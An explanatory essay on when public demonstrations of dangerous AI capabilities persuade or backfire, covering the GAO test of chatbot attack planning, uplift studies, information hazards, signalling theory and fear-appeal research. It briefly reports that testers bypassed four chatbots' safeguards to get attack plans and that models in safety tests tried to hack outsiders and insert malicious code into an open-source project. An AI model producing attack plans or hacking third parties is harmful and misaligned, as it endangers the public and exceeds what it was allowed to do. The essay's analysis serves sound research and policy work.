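# When public demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities persuade and when they backfire

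## What a capability demonstration is and what counts as success

AI companies, nonprofits and government researchers sometimes try to show the public or officials that an AI system can help someone do serious harm. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published one such demonstration on 18 November 2026. That spring, its undercover staff had asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with an attack. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, all four produced feasible plans in under twelve hours, two for a car bomb and two for an attack on the electrical grid. The prompts triggered safeguards in all four cases, but the testers bypassed them each time with common techniques. In ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the study, warned that the same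 information "could be deadly in the hands of a terrorist". The four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

Judging how much that story should worry a reader is harder than it looks, mostly because of problems common to demonstrations of this kind.

### Demonstrations, safety tests, accidents and forecasts

A capability demonstration deliberately shows people outside the team that made it that an AI system can do something dangerous. The danger is usually that someone could misuse the system to cause harm. Some organisations specialise in these demonstrations. CivAI, a nonprofit founded in 2023, builds interactive software for them and has given more than a hundred briefings, on subjects from elder fraud to biological risks. Dmitrii Volkov, who leads research at Palisade, a similar group, describes its work in *High Integrity Research Practices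 at Palisade* as building "demonstrations of AI risks for policymakers and the public". A demonstration can also use a physical prop. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) opens with Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, carrying a dozen test tubes into a White House briefing. The tubes held the ingredients in a chatbot's recipe for a potential pandemic.

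Routine safety tests may use the same methods. Testers list the ways a system could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for those harms, and try hard to make the system perform them. If it can, the developer delays release or fixes the problem first. *Model evaluation for extreme risks (2023)*, an early and influential case for these "dangerous capability evaluations", counted keeping policymakers informed among their uses, so one experiment can serve as both a safety test and a demonstration. A safety tester needs the failures as much as the successes, because a developer who argues that a model is safe to release relies on the model having failed at these tasks. A demonstrator needs only one success, which shows that a system can do something but not how often it will. GAO ran its test once on each of four platforms and succeeded every time, but chatbots that gave way to only half of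 such attempts would still produce that result one time in sixteen.

Unlike an accident, a capability demonstration is arranged for an audience. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took 19 actions to try to hack third parties during safety tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Among other things, they tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. The researchers had given the models internet access and switched off their cyber safety classifiers, but had not planned attacks on outsiders, so the attempts were accidents. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was an accident in the same sense. People may find an accident more convincing than a demonstration because nobody staged it. The distinction becomes less clear when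 somebody decides what to publish about the accident.

A forecast concerns systems that do not exist yet. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do (2024)* distinguishes existing models, which testers can interact with directly, from future models, whose abilities they have to infer from present ones. Many demonstrations also include a forecast, because the presenter shows something mildly dangerous and invites the audience to imagine next year's version. That inference may be reasonable, but it rests on assumptions about progress that the audience has not seen tested.

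### Who is watching

A demonstration usually reaches more people than those it was made for. GAO wrote its report for a senator, and on the same day it released a twelve-minute video about the tests to the public.

Members of the public can respond to a demonstration by changing how they use AI, how they vote and what they demand of their representatives. Most of them cannot check what the demonstration claims, so they have to rely on source credibility, meaning how expert and honest they think the speaker is. Officials can also write laws, pay for defences and order further tests, and they can see in private what a presenter would not put online. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026) describes a closed-door session of this kind, held for members of the US House of Representatives in April 2026.

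Technical experts are best placed to repeat a test, repair the flaw or refute the claim, but to do so they need the details that a cautious demonstrator holds back. GAO did not disclose which platform had produced which plan, and it redacted specific results to prevent misuse. Those precautions were sensible, but they leave an outside specialist who has only the public version with little to work from.

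Investors see a product in the same demonstration, because a model that can do something dangerous is powerful, and AI companies sell powerful models. When the company itself gives the warning, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, listeners may struggle to tell whether it is a warning or an advertisement, and the company may sincerely intend both.

Possible attackers follow the news too, so a demonstration can create what *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) calls an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Bostrom's typology, summarised in *Types of information hazards*, includes data hazards, which come from specific data such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen; idea hazards, which come from a general idea even without details; and attention hazards, which come from drawing notice to a potent idea already in circulation. GAO's redactions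 reduce the data hazard but do little about the attention hazard, since anyone can now read that common techniques defeated the safeguards of four of the most widely used chatbots.

How much this matters depends on who the attackers are. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that a few highly sophisticated attackers will probably think of an easy idea themselves, so publishing it does little harm. If there are many unskilled attackers, it is better not to publish, because many of them would never have had the idea.

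### Warranted concern and the other outcomes

A demonstration succeeds when it produces warranted concern, which is concern in proportion to the danger that the evidence supports. It shouldn't aim to cause as much concern as possible, partly because money and political attention that go to a small danger are unavailable for a large one. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance of some harm. A demonstration that moves a viewer's estimate from 1% to 4% succeeds, but one that moves it from 1% to 40% leaves the estimate further from 5% than it was before. If a viewer starts at 30%, a good demonstration would reassure them and lower their estimate.

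The 5% figure is hard to establish because someone has to judge what the evidence supports, and the demonstration is often a large part of that evidence. Experts can also disagree for years, as they have over the modified H5N1 bird flu viruses that two teams created in laboratories around 2011. The standard is still usable because many errors are large enough to identify without knowing the exact figure.

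A demonstration can end in several ways, and some of the clearest illustrations come from outside AI:

- Warranted concern: in 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, and some experts, Lewis and colleagues write, credit the paper with prompting work on drugs against smallpox.
- Dismissal, in which the audience hears the warning and does not change its view: The Intercept (2018) reported that US weapons operators had grown so used to warnings from a faulty product that those of a simulated breach did not register.
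- Excess alarm: in 2013 two papers described a new botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and other laboratories contradicted this once they had the bacterium.
- Resignation, in which people accept the danger and conclude that nothing will help: a pensioner hears a cloned voice, decides that phone fraud is now unstoppable, and never agrees a password with the family.
- Lost trust in the speaker: a research group announces that an AI system broke into a bank, admits a week later that the staff had typed in the password, and finds that nobody listens to its next warning.
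- Help to attackers: American worry about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons programme of its own, according to a history that Lewis and colleagues cite.

A demonstration backfires when it leaves matters worse than silence would have, whether by causing excessive alarm or resignation, reducing trust, or helping attackers. If people merely dismiss the demonstration, the effort is wasted, but this does not count as backfire.

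Withholding information can also do harm. The scientists who reported the botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence to keep it from attackers, which limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment or notice that the original finding was doubtful. A single demonstration can both produce warranted concern and backfire. Critics of the mousepox paper thought it pointed the way to a smallpox virus that vaccines could not stop. If an attacker did learn something from it, the paper had both effects, and no one outside that attacker's circle would know.

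### Uplift

CivAI calls its demonstrations "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". Firsthand use shows whether the software performs the task, but not how much it adds to what a patient person could already do with a search engine and a library.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with the AI system than with the tools already available. Without knowing the uplift, we can tell little about the danger from a report that a model did something dangerous. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, described tests of ten chatbots by the campaign group CCDH in which ChatGPT gave campus maps of a high school to users interested in school violence. Many schools already post their maps online, and in those cases the chatbot would save an attacker only a few minutes, though it plainly should not provide the maps.

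GAO acknowledged that the information in its attack plans "wasn't new" and said the danger was speed, since the chatbots assembled in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. This claim of uplift is plausible, but GAO's summary describes no second team that drew up the same plans without a chatbot, so readers have to take the estimate of "weeks or months" on trust.

To measure uplift properly, researchers give one group the AI system plus the internet and another group the internet alone, have both attempt the same task, and divide the first group's success rate by the second's. A ratio of 1 means no uplift. This is slow and expensive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory (2025)* reports a pilot study of this design that was too small to give a statistically significant result.

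Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to work, without instruction, through tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 participants with AI, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). A film of the four who succeeded with AI would have been truthful and alarming, but it would not have shown viewers that people without AI succeeded at a similar rate.

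The trial leaves open whether the AI helped, because so few people finished that the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated the uplift on a typical task at about 1.4, with a wide margin of uncertainty that included no effect.

Results differ for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written, multiple-choice and programming problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert baseline. Nearly 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the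 safeguards.

The most likely explanation for the gap is that answering questions about laboratory work is a different skill from doing it. Hong and colleagues found that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but that the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for cloning DNA. An honest demonstrator could alarm an audience with the computer study or reassure it with the laboratory trial. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, well behind those on sale at the end of 2026, so neither ratio is a reliable estimate of current uplift.

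Uplift also varies with the person. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* frames the question as what a model can enable "a particular actor" to accomplish and, in some cases, what the model can accomplish by itself. A trained virologist gains little from an explanation that would greatly improve a beginner's chances. The baseline also shifts. Researchers told the House members at the April session that extremists increasingly use AI models without safety guardrails. Where those models are good enough, the baseline should include them among the tools already available.

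Demonstrating uplift can create an information hazard. Lewis and colleagues treat information as high-risk when it gives someone a significant capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available, which is nearly the definition of uplift. A demonstration of something anyone could look up is safe to publish but gives little reason for concern. When the uplift is large, the audience has good reason to worry, but the details that would prove it are also the ones the demonstrator has good reason to withhold.

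### The evidence available

Several kinds of evidence help explain why some demonstrations persuade and others backfire. Theory can be used to work out how far a sensible listener should change their mind when a warning comes from someone who stands to gain by it, though actual listeners may respond differently. Experimenters can randomly assign people to different warnings to isolate a cause, but they usually have to rely on short messages and questionnaire answers. Surveys record what people think of AI companies' warnings but rarely show why they think it. Biologists and computer security researchers have customs about what to publish and when, but they developed these mainly with attackers and defenders in mind and gave less thought to a frightened public. Case histories involve real stakes and consequences, but we can't observe what would have happened if, for example, the mousepox paper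 had not been published in 2001.

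## Theory: how much a warning from an interested party should move its audience

When listeners cannot check a warning themselves, it should move them less the more often the speaker would give the same warning about a harmless system. A speaker who profits from alarm may do so quite often.

### Bayes' rule and false alarms

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. On hearing a warning, a listener multiplies the old odds by a number called the likelihood ratio:

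new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. An independent tester reports danger 90% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it is not. The tester's warning is 9 times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise the listener's odds from 1:9 to 1:1, or 50%. A company that profits from looking powerful also reports a real danger 90% of the time, but it reports an unreal one 60% of the time. Its warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise the listener's estimate to about 14%.

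Suppose 100 out of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous. The tester warns about 90 of those and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so half of the tester's warnings are right. The company warns about the same 90 dangerous systems and 540 harmless ones, so one in seven of its warnings is right.

Better detection would hardly make the company's warning more persuasive. Even if the company caught every real danger, its warning would raise the listener's estimate of the probability of danger only to about 16%. The listener also does not have to decide whether the company is lying, since a 60% false-alarm rate could come from cynical press officers or from sincere researchers who frighten easily.

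If six companies with these error rates judged the danger independently, their combined warnings would raise the listener's estimate of the probability of danger to 56%, slightly higher than the one tester's warning would. But rival AI companies share a commercial motive, so they probably tend to make the same errors, and their combined warnings should then raise the estimate less.

The company's silence would be more informative than its warning. It stays silent about 10% of real dangers and 40% of unreal ones, so silence divides the odds that the danger is real by four and lowers the listener's probability from 10% to under 3%. This assumes that the company has no special reason to hide a real danger, but a company that fears lawsuits has one.

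### Cheap talk, costly signals and verifiable disclosure

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing to send it, isn't bound by it, and can't be checked on it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a listener who acts on the message, where the two have interests that only partly agree. In equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reports only which interval the truth falls in.

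Suppose danger is measured from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The public wants its concern to match the danger exactly, and the company wants it 10 points higher. If the public believed exact figures, the company would add 10 to each. Once the public learned to subtract 10, the company would add more, so exact figures would be unreliable. The company can still credibly report whether the danger is "below 30" or "above 30", and the public then settles on the midpoint, 15 or 65. When the danger is exactly 30, the company wants concern of 40, which is equally far from both midpoints. It prefers 15 when the danger is lower and 65 when it is higher, so it has no reason to misreport. If the company wanted 25 or more points of extra concern, the public would learn nothing from its reports.

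In this example, the reassuring message narrows the danger to a 30-point range, while the alarming one leaves a 70-point range. A listener should therefore expect vague warnings from a company that benefits from alarm.

A speaker can be more convincing by sending a costly message, but the cost must be higher for a dishonest speaker than for an honest one. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) considers employers who cannot see how able an applicant is and look at education instead. Suppose a less able worker is worth 1 to the employer and an able one 2, and each unit of education costs the less able worker 1 and the able worker 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. The able worker spends 0.75 on education and keeps 1.25, which is more than the 1 he would earn without it. The less able worker would spend 1.5 and keep only 0.5, so he does not get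 the education. The employer can then tell them apart, even if the education teaches them nothing. If the 1.5 units cost everyone 0.75, both kinds of worker would buy them and the employer could not tell them apart.

The speaker can also offer proof. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a seller who can hide facts about his product but cannot misstate them, perhaps because the buyer can verify them "by a product demonstration". If the buyer can tell when something is missing, hiding it does no good. The seller with the best facts shows them, so the buyer thinks worse of everyone who shows nothing. The seller with the next best facts then shows his to avoid being judged with the rest, and this continues until everything is disclosed.

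This chain of reasoning fails in a couple of places for AI demonstrations. In the model, the seller has only one reason to hide a fact, but a demonstrator who withholds a recipe for a toxin may be hiding a weak result or protecting the public. The audience therefore can't assume the worst about what is missing, and a demonstrator who exaggerates can cite the information hazard as a reason to withhold details.

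Audiences also have limited attention. Milgrom (2008) models a buyer who can absorb only some of the results, and finds an equilibrium in which the seller always shows the most favourable ones. A demonstration often has room for just one result. Suppose a dangerous system does something frightening in half of all runs, and a harmless one does so in 5%. If a listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the system is dangerous, a frightening result from a single run chosen in advance should raise that to 53%. If the demonstrator instead made 20 runs and showed the worst, the listener should move only to about 15%, even though the film could be identical, because a harmless system would produce at least one frightening run 64% of the time. Investors have the same difficulty. Milgrom's paper, *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, begins with a share offering at which the firm's officers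 give an "impressive demonstration of its new technology".

### Whether withholding a product is costly

A company can back its warning by keeping the product off the market, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. This looks like a costly signal, and it may pass Spence's test, because a company gives up more profit by withholding a harmless model than a dangerous one, whose profits would have been reduced by lawsuits and scandal. If that deters enough pretenders to cut the false-alarm rate from 60% to 20%, the likelihood ratio rises to 4.5, and the listener's estimate of the probability of danger rises from 10% to 33%. The company's word alone would raise it to 14%, and the tester's warning would raise it to 50%.

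Publicity can undo the gain. Suppose releasing a harmless model earns 100, releasing a dangerous one earns 20 after lawsuits, and withholding either brings publicity worth 50. The company with the dangerous model withholds it and the company with the harmless one releases it, so the audience learns a lot from the decision. If the publicity is worth 120, both withhold. The false-alarm rate then rises back to 60% or more, and the listener puts the chance of danger at 14% or less. Publicity worth only 10 would also remove the signal, because even the company with the dangerous model would release it unless conscience stopped it.

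A company may also give up less by withholding than it appears to. It may delay for only a few weeks, sell to selected customers in the meantime, or lack the computing power to serve everyone anyway. To judge how much the gesture is worth, an outsider has to estimate what the company gave up minus what it gained, and the company has most of the figures.

Reputation might instead make warnings somewhat credible. Spence chose job applicants because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, whereas AI companies issue warnings often. But a company can build a reputation for accuracy only if its audience eventually learns whether its warnings were right. Spence's employer learns how able a worker is some time after hiring him, but when a company withholds a model, few outsiders ever learn whether it was as dangerous as the company said. If a rival releases a comparable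 model, they can partly check the claim, although defences may also have improved by then.

### The argument that fear is advertising

Whether the false-alarm rate is nearer 10% or 60% depends a good deal on what companies gain by frightening people. Many critics think they gain a lot. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call talk of "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity, "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios". They argue that such talk makes the technology's creators look powerful, "if not godlike".

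A company can advertise its model by warning that it may be too strong. The warning makes the same claim as a boast about having the strongest model, but the company sounds reluctant, and newspapers carry the story free. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's training and failures. They resemble the list of side effects in a drug commercial, except that companies volunteer them, and the article suggests that the frightening stories in them may be "the best advertising money can't buy".

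Fear of the future may also distract people from present harms. Bender and Hanna set p(doom) beside the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters in January 2020 because face-recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to footage of a thief. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender making a similar point in a BBC article, "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". She says the companies are telling people to "look over here" and ignore environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour.

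Critics also suspect that AI companies use warnings to influence regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts them with the American cigarette executives who decided in December 1953 to answer the science on smoking by asking for more research. The cigarette companies sowed doubt about a present harm, while AI companies, he argues, flood the debate with possible future ones. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute likewise treats executives' talk of danger as a tactic for holding off regulators. Some AI enthusiasts share the suspicion. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, from the AI education company deeplearning.ai, says those who spread alarm include companies promoting the power of their technology and companies seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules bent to suit the firms they govern. A reader can therefore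 find the warnings self-serving without thinking that AI is overrated.

Companies in other industries manage without such warnings. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport, a computer scientist, calls them "doom trolling" and sees them as a choice, arguing that firms could build and promote very useful AI products without any fear of causing catastrophe.

The argument doesn't require anyone to lie. A large company employs people with many different worries, and its press office influences which ones reach the public. If the office prefers worries that make the product look strong, the company's false-alarm rate will be high even if every researcher is sincere, just as it would be if the company showed only the worst of 20 runs.

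### Replies to the argument

*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book against building superhuman AI, argues that AI executives' motives have no bearing on how smart machines would behave. It adds that finding out whether the work is dangerous requires examining the technology rather than press releases.

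That is right, but Bayes' rule limits how far suspicion should lower the listener's estimate. At most, a self-serving motive brings the likelihood ratio down to 1, which makes the warning worthless and leaves the estimate at 10%. The estimate should fall below 10% only if the company warns more often about harmless systems than about dangerous ones. Suspicion of the company's motive therefore doesn't justify concluding that there is nothing to fear, since a self-serving warning can still be true.

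The LessWrong post *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their ...* defends the companies by noting that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, was publishing his worries before any of today's leading AI companies existed, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk gave reducing the danger as their reason for founding OpenAI. This is good evidence that the fear did not begin as marketing. It is weaker evidence for a company's claims about its latest model, because a company can benefit from voicing a worry it has sincerely held for years. The post adds that companies would not spend much on safety if the talk were only marketing. By Spence's test, this evidence is weaker than it seems, because safety work also makes a model easier to sell, so a company that was only pretending to worry would still pay for some of it.

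Warning that its own product is dangerous can hurt a company. If it publishes evidence that its chatbot helps poisoners, it gives legislators a reason to regulate it and plaintiffs' lawyers evidence to use in court, and it may lose a hospital or a bank as a customer. Cigarette executives evidently thought that admitting danger would hurt them. Either AI companies have found a way to benefit from admitting danger that the tobacco industry did not, or some of them are saying things that go against their commercial interest.

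How much a listener should discount an interested party's warning may depend on what the warning admits. "AI could one day threaten humanity" is close to cheap talk, even when the speaker believes every word, because it names no product and would be of little use in court. "The model we have sold since March gave a stranger working instructions for a nerve agent" names a product, a date and a fault. It is a statement against interest, a claim that appears to harm the interests of the person who makes it, so a listener should discount it much less.

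Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a bind for honest AI companies. If they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars speeding up development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". Yet they work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, so they may well be the first to know about a real danger. They are like the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model, who knows more than the listener and whose claims the listener can't check. More eloquent warnings won't change that, but letting an outsider test the model might.

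Theory can't establish how often companies exaggerate. The 90%, 60% and 20% in the examples are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. Two listeners can both reason correctly and reach different estimates. One who thinks the company's false-alarm rate is 85% should raise their estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to 10.5%, while one who thinks the rate is 30% should raise it to 25%. To measure the rate, a researcher would have to count the harmless systems the company kept quiet about as well as the ones it warned about, and would then have to establish which dangers were real. That last step is especially hard because people who heed a warning may prevent the harm that would have proved it right.

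### Sceptics who expected the result

Some viewers trust a demonstration completely and still don't change their minds. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains why in his forum post *A shortcoming of concrete demonstrations as AGI risk advocacy* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). A well-informed optimist sees from the code and training data that the system was bound to behave as it did. Nothing terrible or surprising happened, so the optimist sees no reason to worry more.

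A viewer who is unmoved by a demonstration can be reasoning well. If the viewer was 95% sure that the system would behave this way whether or not AI is dangerous overall, the likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 95, or 1. Milgrom calls such a signal neutral. Independent verification would make a distrusted company's warning more credible, but it would not move this viewer, who already believes the result.

Byrnes warns that behaviour can seem obvious in hindsight to people who would not have predicted it. Asking viewers to write down a prediction first would identify some of them. But he accepts that others did see it coming, and thinks any mistake they are making lies elsewhere, perhaps in their assumptions about people or institutions. One optimist who commented on the post called the description an acceptable caricature of his view. He would go on ignoring demonstrations in which people tell an AI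 to pursue a goal and it does so, but he said his view would shift if an AI trained only to predict text turned into an agent single-mindedly pursuing a goal of its own.

Something similar can happen with misuse. A virologist may already assume that a chatbot can recite a protocol, and may believe that a lack of bench skill stops amateurs. Another video of a chatbot reciting a protocol should not change her view. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested her belief about bench skill, because novices had to do the work themselves.

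Another commenter thought that Byrnes was giving up too easily and that the demonstrations so far had been weak. The commenter compared skeptics to a man who laughs at the blueprints for a gun, and then at the gun, but stops laughing when someone shoots an apple out of his hand. Byrnes agreed that a stronger demonstration would persuade some people. He thought it would not persuade someone who believes that nobody would be stupid enough to switch on a lethal AI, or that managers and governments would step in, because a demonstration of an AI's capabilities doesn't address beliefs about how people would behave. For such viewers he suggested evidence about people, including the case of a user who got access to an AI and asked it to destroy humanity.

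## Experiments on fear, trust and repeated warnings outside AI

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a warning should change someone's beliefs, but frightened people don't usually do the calculation. Psychologists have studied how people actually respond for more than seventy years by warning volunteers about tooth decay, tetanus, cigarettes and icy roads. In most of these experiments, the volunteers could protect themselves, for instance by getting vaccinated. Someone watching a chatbot plan an attack on the electrical grid usually can't, so some of the findings apply to AI demonstrations better than others.

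### Fear and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. One widely used account of why some fear appeals work and others fail is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte set out in 1992 in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*. As Witte (1995) explains in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, a person responds to a frightening message in steps:

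1. The person judges the threat, asking how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the rest of the message.
2. If the threat seems serious, the person judges efficacy, asking whether the recommended action works and whether they could carry it out.
3. If efficacy seems to outweigh the threat, the person acts to reduce the danger. If the threat seems to outweigh efficacy, they reduce their fear instead, by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or deciding that someone is manipulating them.

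Efficacy information is the part of a warning where people learn what they can do and that it works. If a warning leaves it out, people fall back on what they already believe. For example, someone who thinks sunscreen will prevent skin cancer buys sunscreen, while someone who thinks it is too late stops thinking about skin cancer.

The model predicts that if a message makes the threat look steadily worse but adds nothing about the remedy, people will become more willing to act until the threat seems too great for them to deal with, and then they will give up.

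A good remedy is not enough if people don't feel threatened. In 1988 US health and environmental officials urged the occupants of 80 million homes to test for radon, a natural radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. Tests were cheap and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but most people assumed their own levels were below average and did nothing.

Frightened people may also become hostile towards the speaker. *Appeal to fear in health care* reports that Janis and Feshbach, who ran an early experiment in 1953, listed aggression towards the communicator among the defensive reactions to fear. So when a viewer dismisses an AI company's warning by saying "they're just hyping their product", it is hard to tell whether they have reasoned soundly about the company's motives or are looking for a way to feel less afraid.

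### The pooled experiments and the dispute over them

Researchers combine experiments in meta-analyses and often express the size of an effect as d. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If d is 0.29, the average person who saw a frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

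Witte and Mike Allen combined more than a hundred articles in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000). Stronger fear appeals changed attitudes (r = .14), intentions (r = .11) and behaviour (r = .15, or a d of about 0.3) a little more than weaker ones did, as Allen and Witte (2004) report in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*, a French version of the article. Stronger appeals also produced more defensive reactions (r = .20), so the same campaign could increase both compliance and denial. Witte's model predicts that the effect of threat depends on efficacy. Witte and Allen found no significant evidence of this, but they cautioned against drawing conclusions from that result.

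Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The average effect size for attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29, rising to 0.43 for messages with efficacy information and falling to 0.21 for messages without it. They found no type of message, advice or audience for which fear appeals did reliable harm on average. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones.

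A later meta-analysis, Bigsby and Albarracín's *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022), separated the two parts of efficacy: whether the recommended action works and whether people are capable of it. It found an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour across 158 comparisons. The effect was 0.35 for messages that said the action works and 0.18 for messages that said nothing about it. Telling people they were capable of the action made no difference (0.29 against 0.31), but this result is tentative because only one of the 84 manuscripts included a test that varied this reassurance on its own. An earlier review, *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, had concluded that people's confidence in their own ability mattered most.

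Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, argue that most of this research cannot test the theory, because a proper test must vary threat and efficacy independently and then measure behaviour. They found only six studies that did both. In those six, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed it only when threat was high (d = 0.71). They recommend threatening messages only where a pilot study has shown that the campaign raises efficacy. Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) went further, arguing that confronting people with a threat changes their behaviour only under "specific, rare circumstances".

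Six studies are not many, but it is reasonable to ask for evidence about behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study had measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled 13 experiments and found that threatening messages strongly increased fear (r = .64) but did not significantly change how people drove in the laboratory.

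Both camps agree that people need to hear about a remedy that works, but they disagree about whether fear without one does a little good or none. The averages also hide large differences between experiments. In an anti-smoking experiment by Wong and Cappella (2009), which Tannenbaum and colleagues include, the more threatening message had no effect when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large one when it was high (0.81). In another, by Leventhal and Watts (1966), smokers who got the more frightening message were much less likely than the comparison group to follow its advice (−1.57), even though it contained efficacy information. That experiment had only 52 smokers, but some campaigns can still do harm when the average effect is positive.

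These studies also count a message as successful if it moves people towards its advice, whether or not the advice is sound. Smart and Fejer (1974) tested warnings about marijuana and about a drug that does not exist. The marijuana warnings hardly changed young people's intentions, but the warning about the invented drug had an effect of 1.66, one of the largest in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection, presumably because nobody had experience or opinions that contradicted it. Most people have none that contradict a claim about AI and pathogens either, so a demonstration might persuade them easily whether or not the danger is real. Measuring whether concern is warranted requires comparing people's estimates of the danger with the evidence, which the fear-appeal studies seldom did.

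### Speakers with something to gain or lose

Tannenbaum and colleagues suspected that a fear appeal would work better from a respected public institution than from a company with something to sell, but they couldn't test this because too few experiments described the speaker.

A few experiments varied the speaker's credibility. Fukada (1975) gave Japanese women messages recommending a one-off health check. When both credibility and efficacy were low, the frightening message did slightly worse than the comparison (d = −0.19). Greater efficacy alone raised the effect to 0.31, greater credibility alone raised it to 0.58, and the two together raised it to 0.89. Each figure comes from only 76 people, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Umeh (2012) also found a larger effect for a credible source (0.25 against 0.06). De Hoog and colleagues (2008), with 30 people per comparison, found a smaller one.

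A speaker with little credibility can gain some by arguing against their own interest. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, had people read either a prosecutor's or a convicted criminal's views on how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* cites the experiment as evidence that people place more trust in speakers who have nothing to gain.

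Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, looked at why this happens. Listeners may suspect that a speaker knows only one side of a subject, or knows the truth but shades it to please the audience. In the experiment, people read a speech in favour of protecting the environment. Readers who had been told that the speaker had a business background or was addressing a business audience expected him to take the other side. They found him less biased and more persuasive than readers who had expected an environmentalist speech did.

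The advantage therefore comes from surprise, which depends on what the audience believes about the speaker. A company that admits its chatbot can help a poisoner will impress people who expect companies to hide faults. People who already believe that AI companies advertise through fear will find the same admission predictable, and may give the company no credit even if it loses customers by speaking up. An admission that neither group expects, such as one about a leak of customers' private conversations, ought to impress both.

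The marketing researchers Friestad and Wright (1994) argue in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that people learn over their lives how persuaders work, and that recognising a tactic changes what it means to them. A shop assistant's compliment may please a shopper, but once she recognises it as a sales technique, she starts to wonder what the assistant wants.

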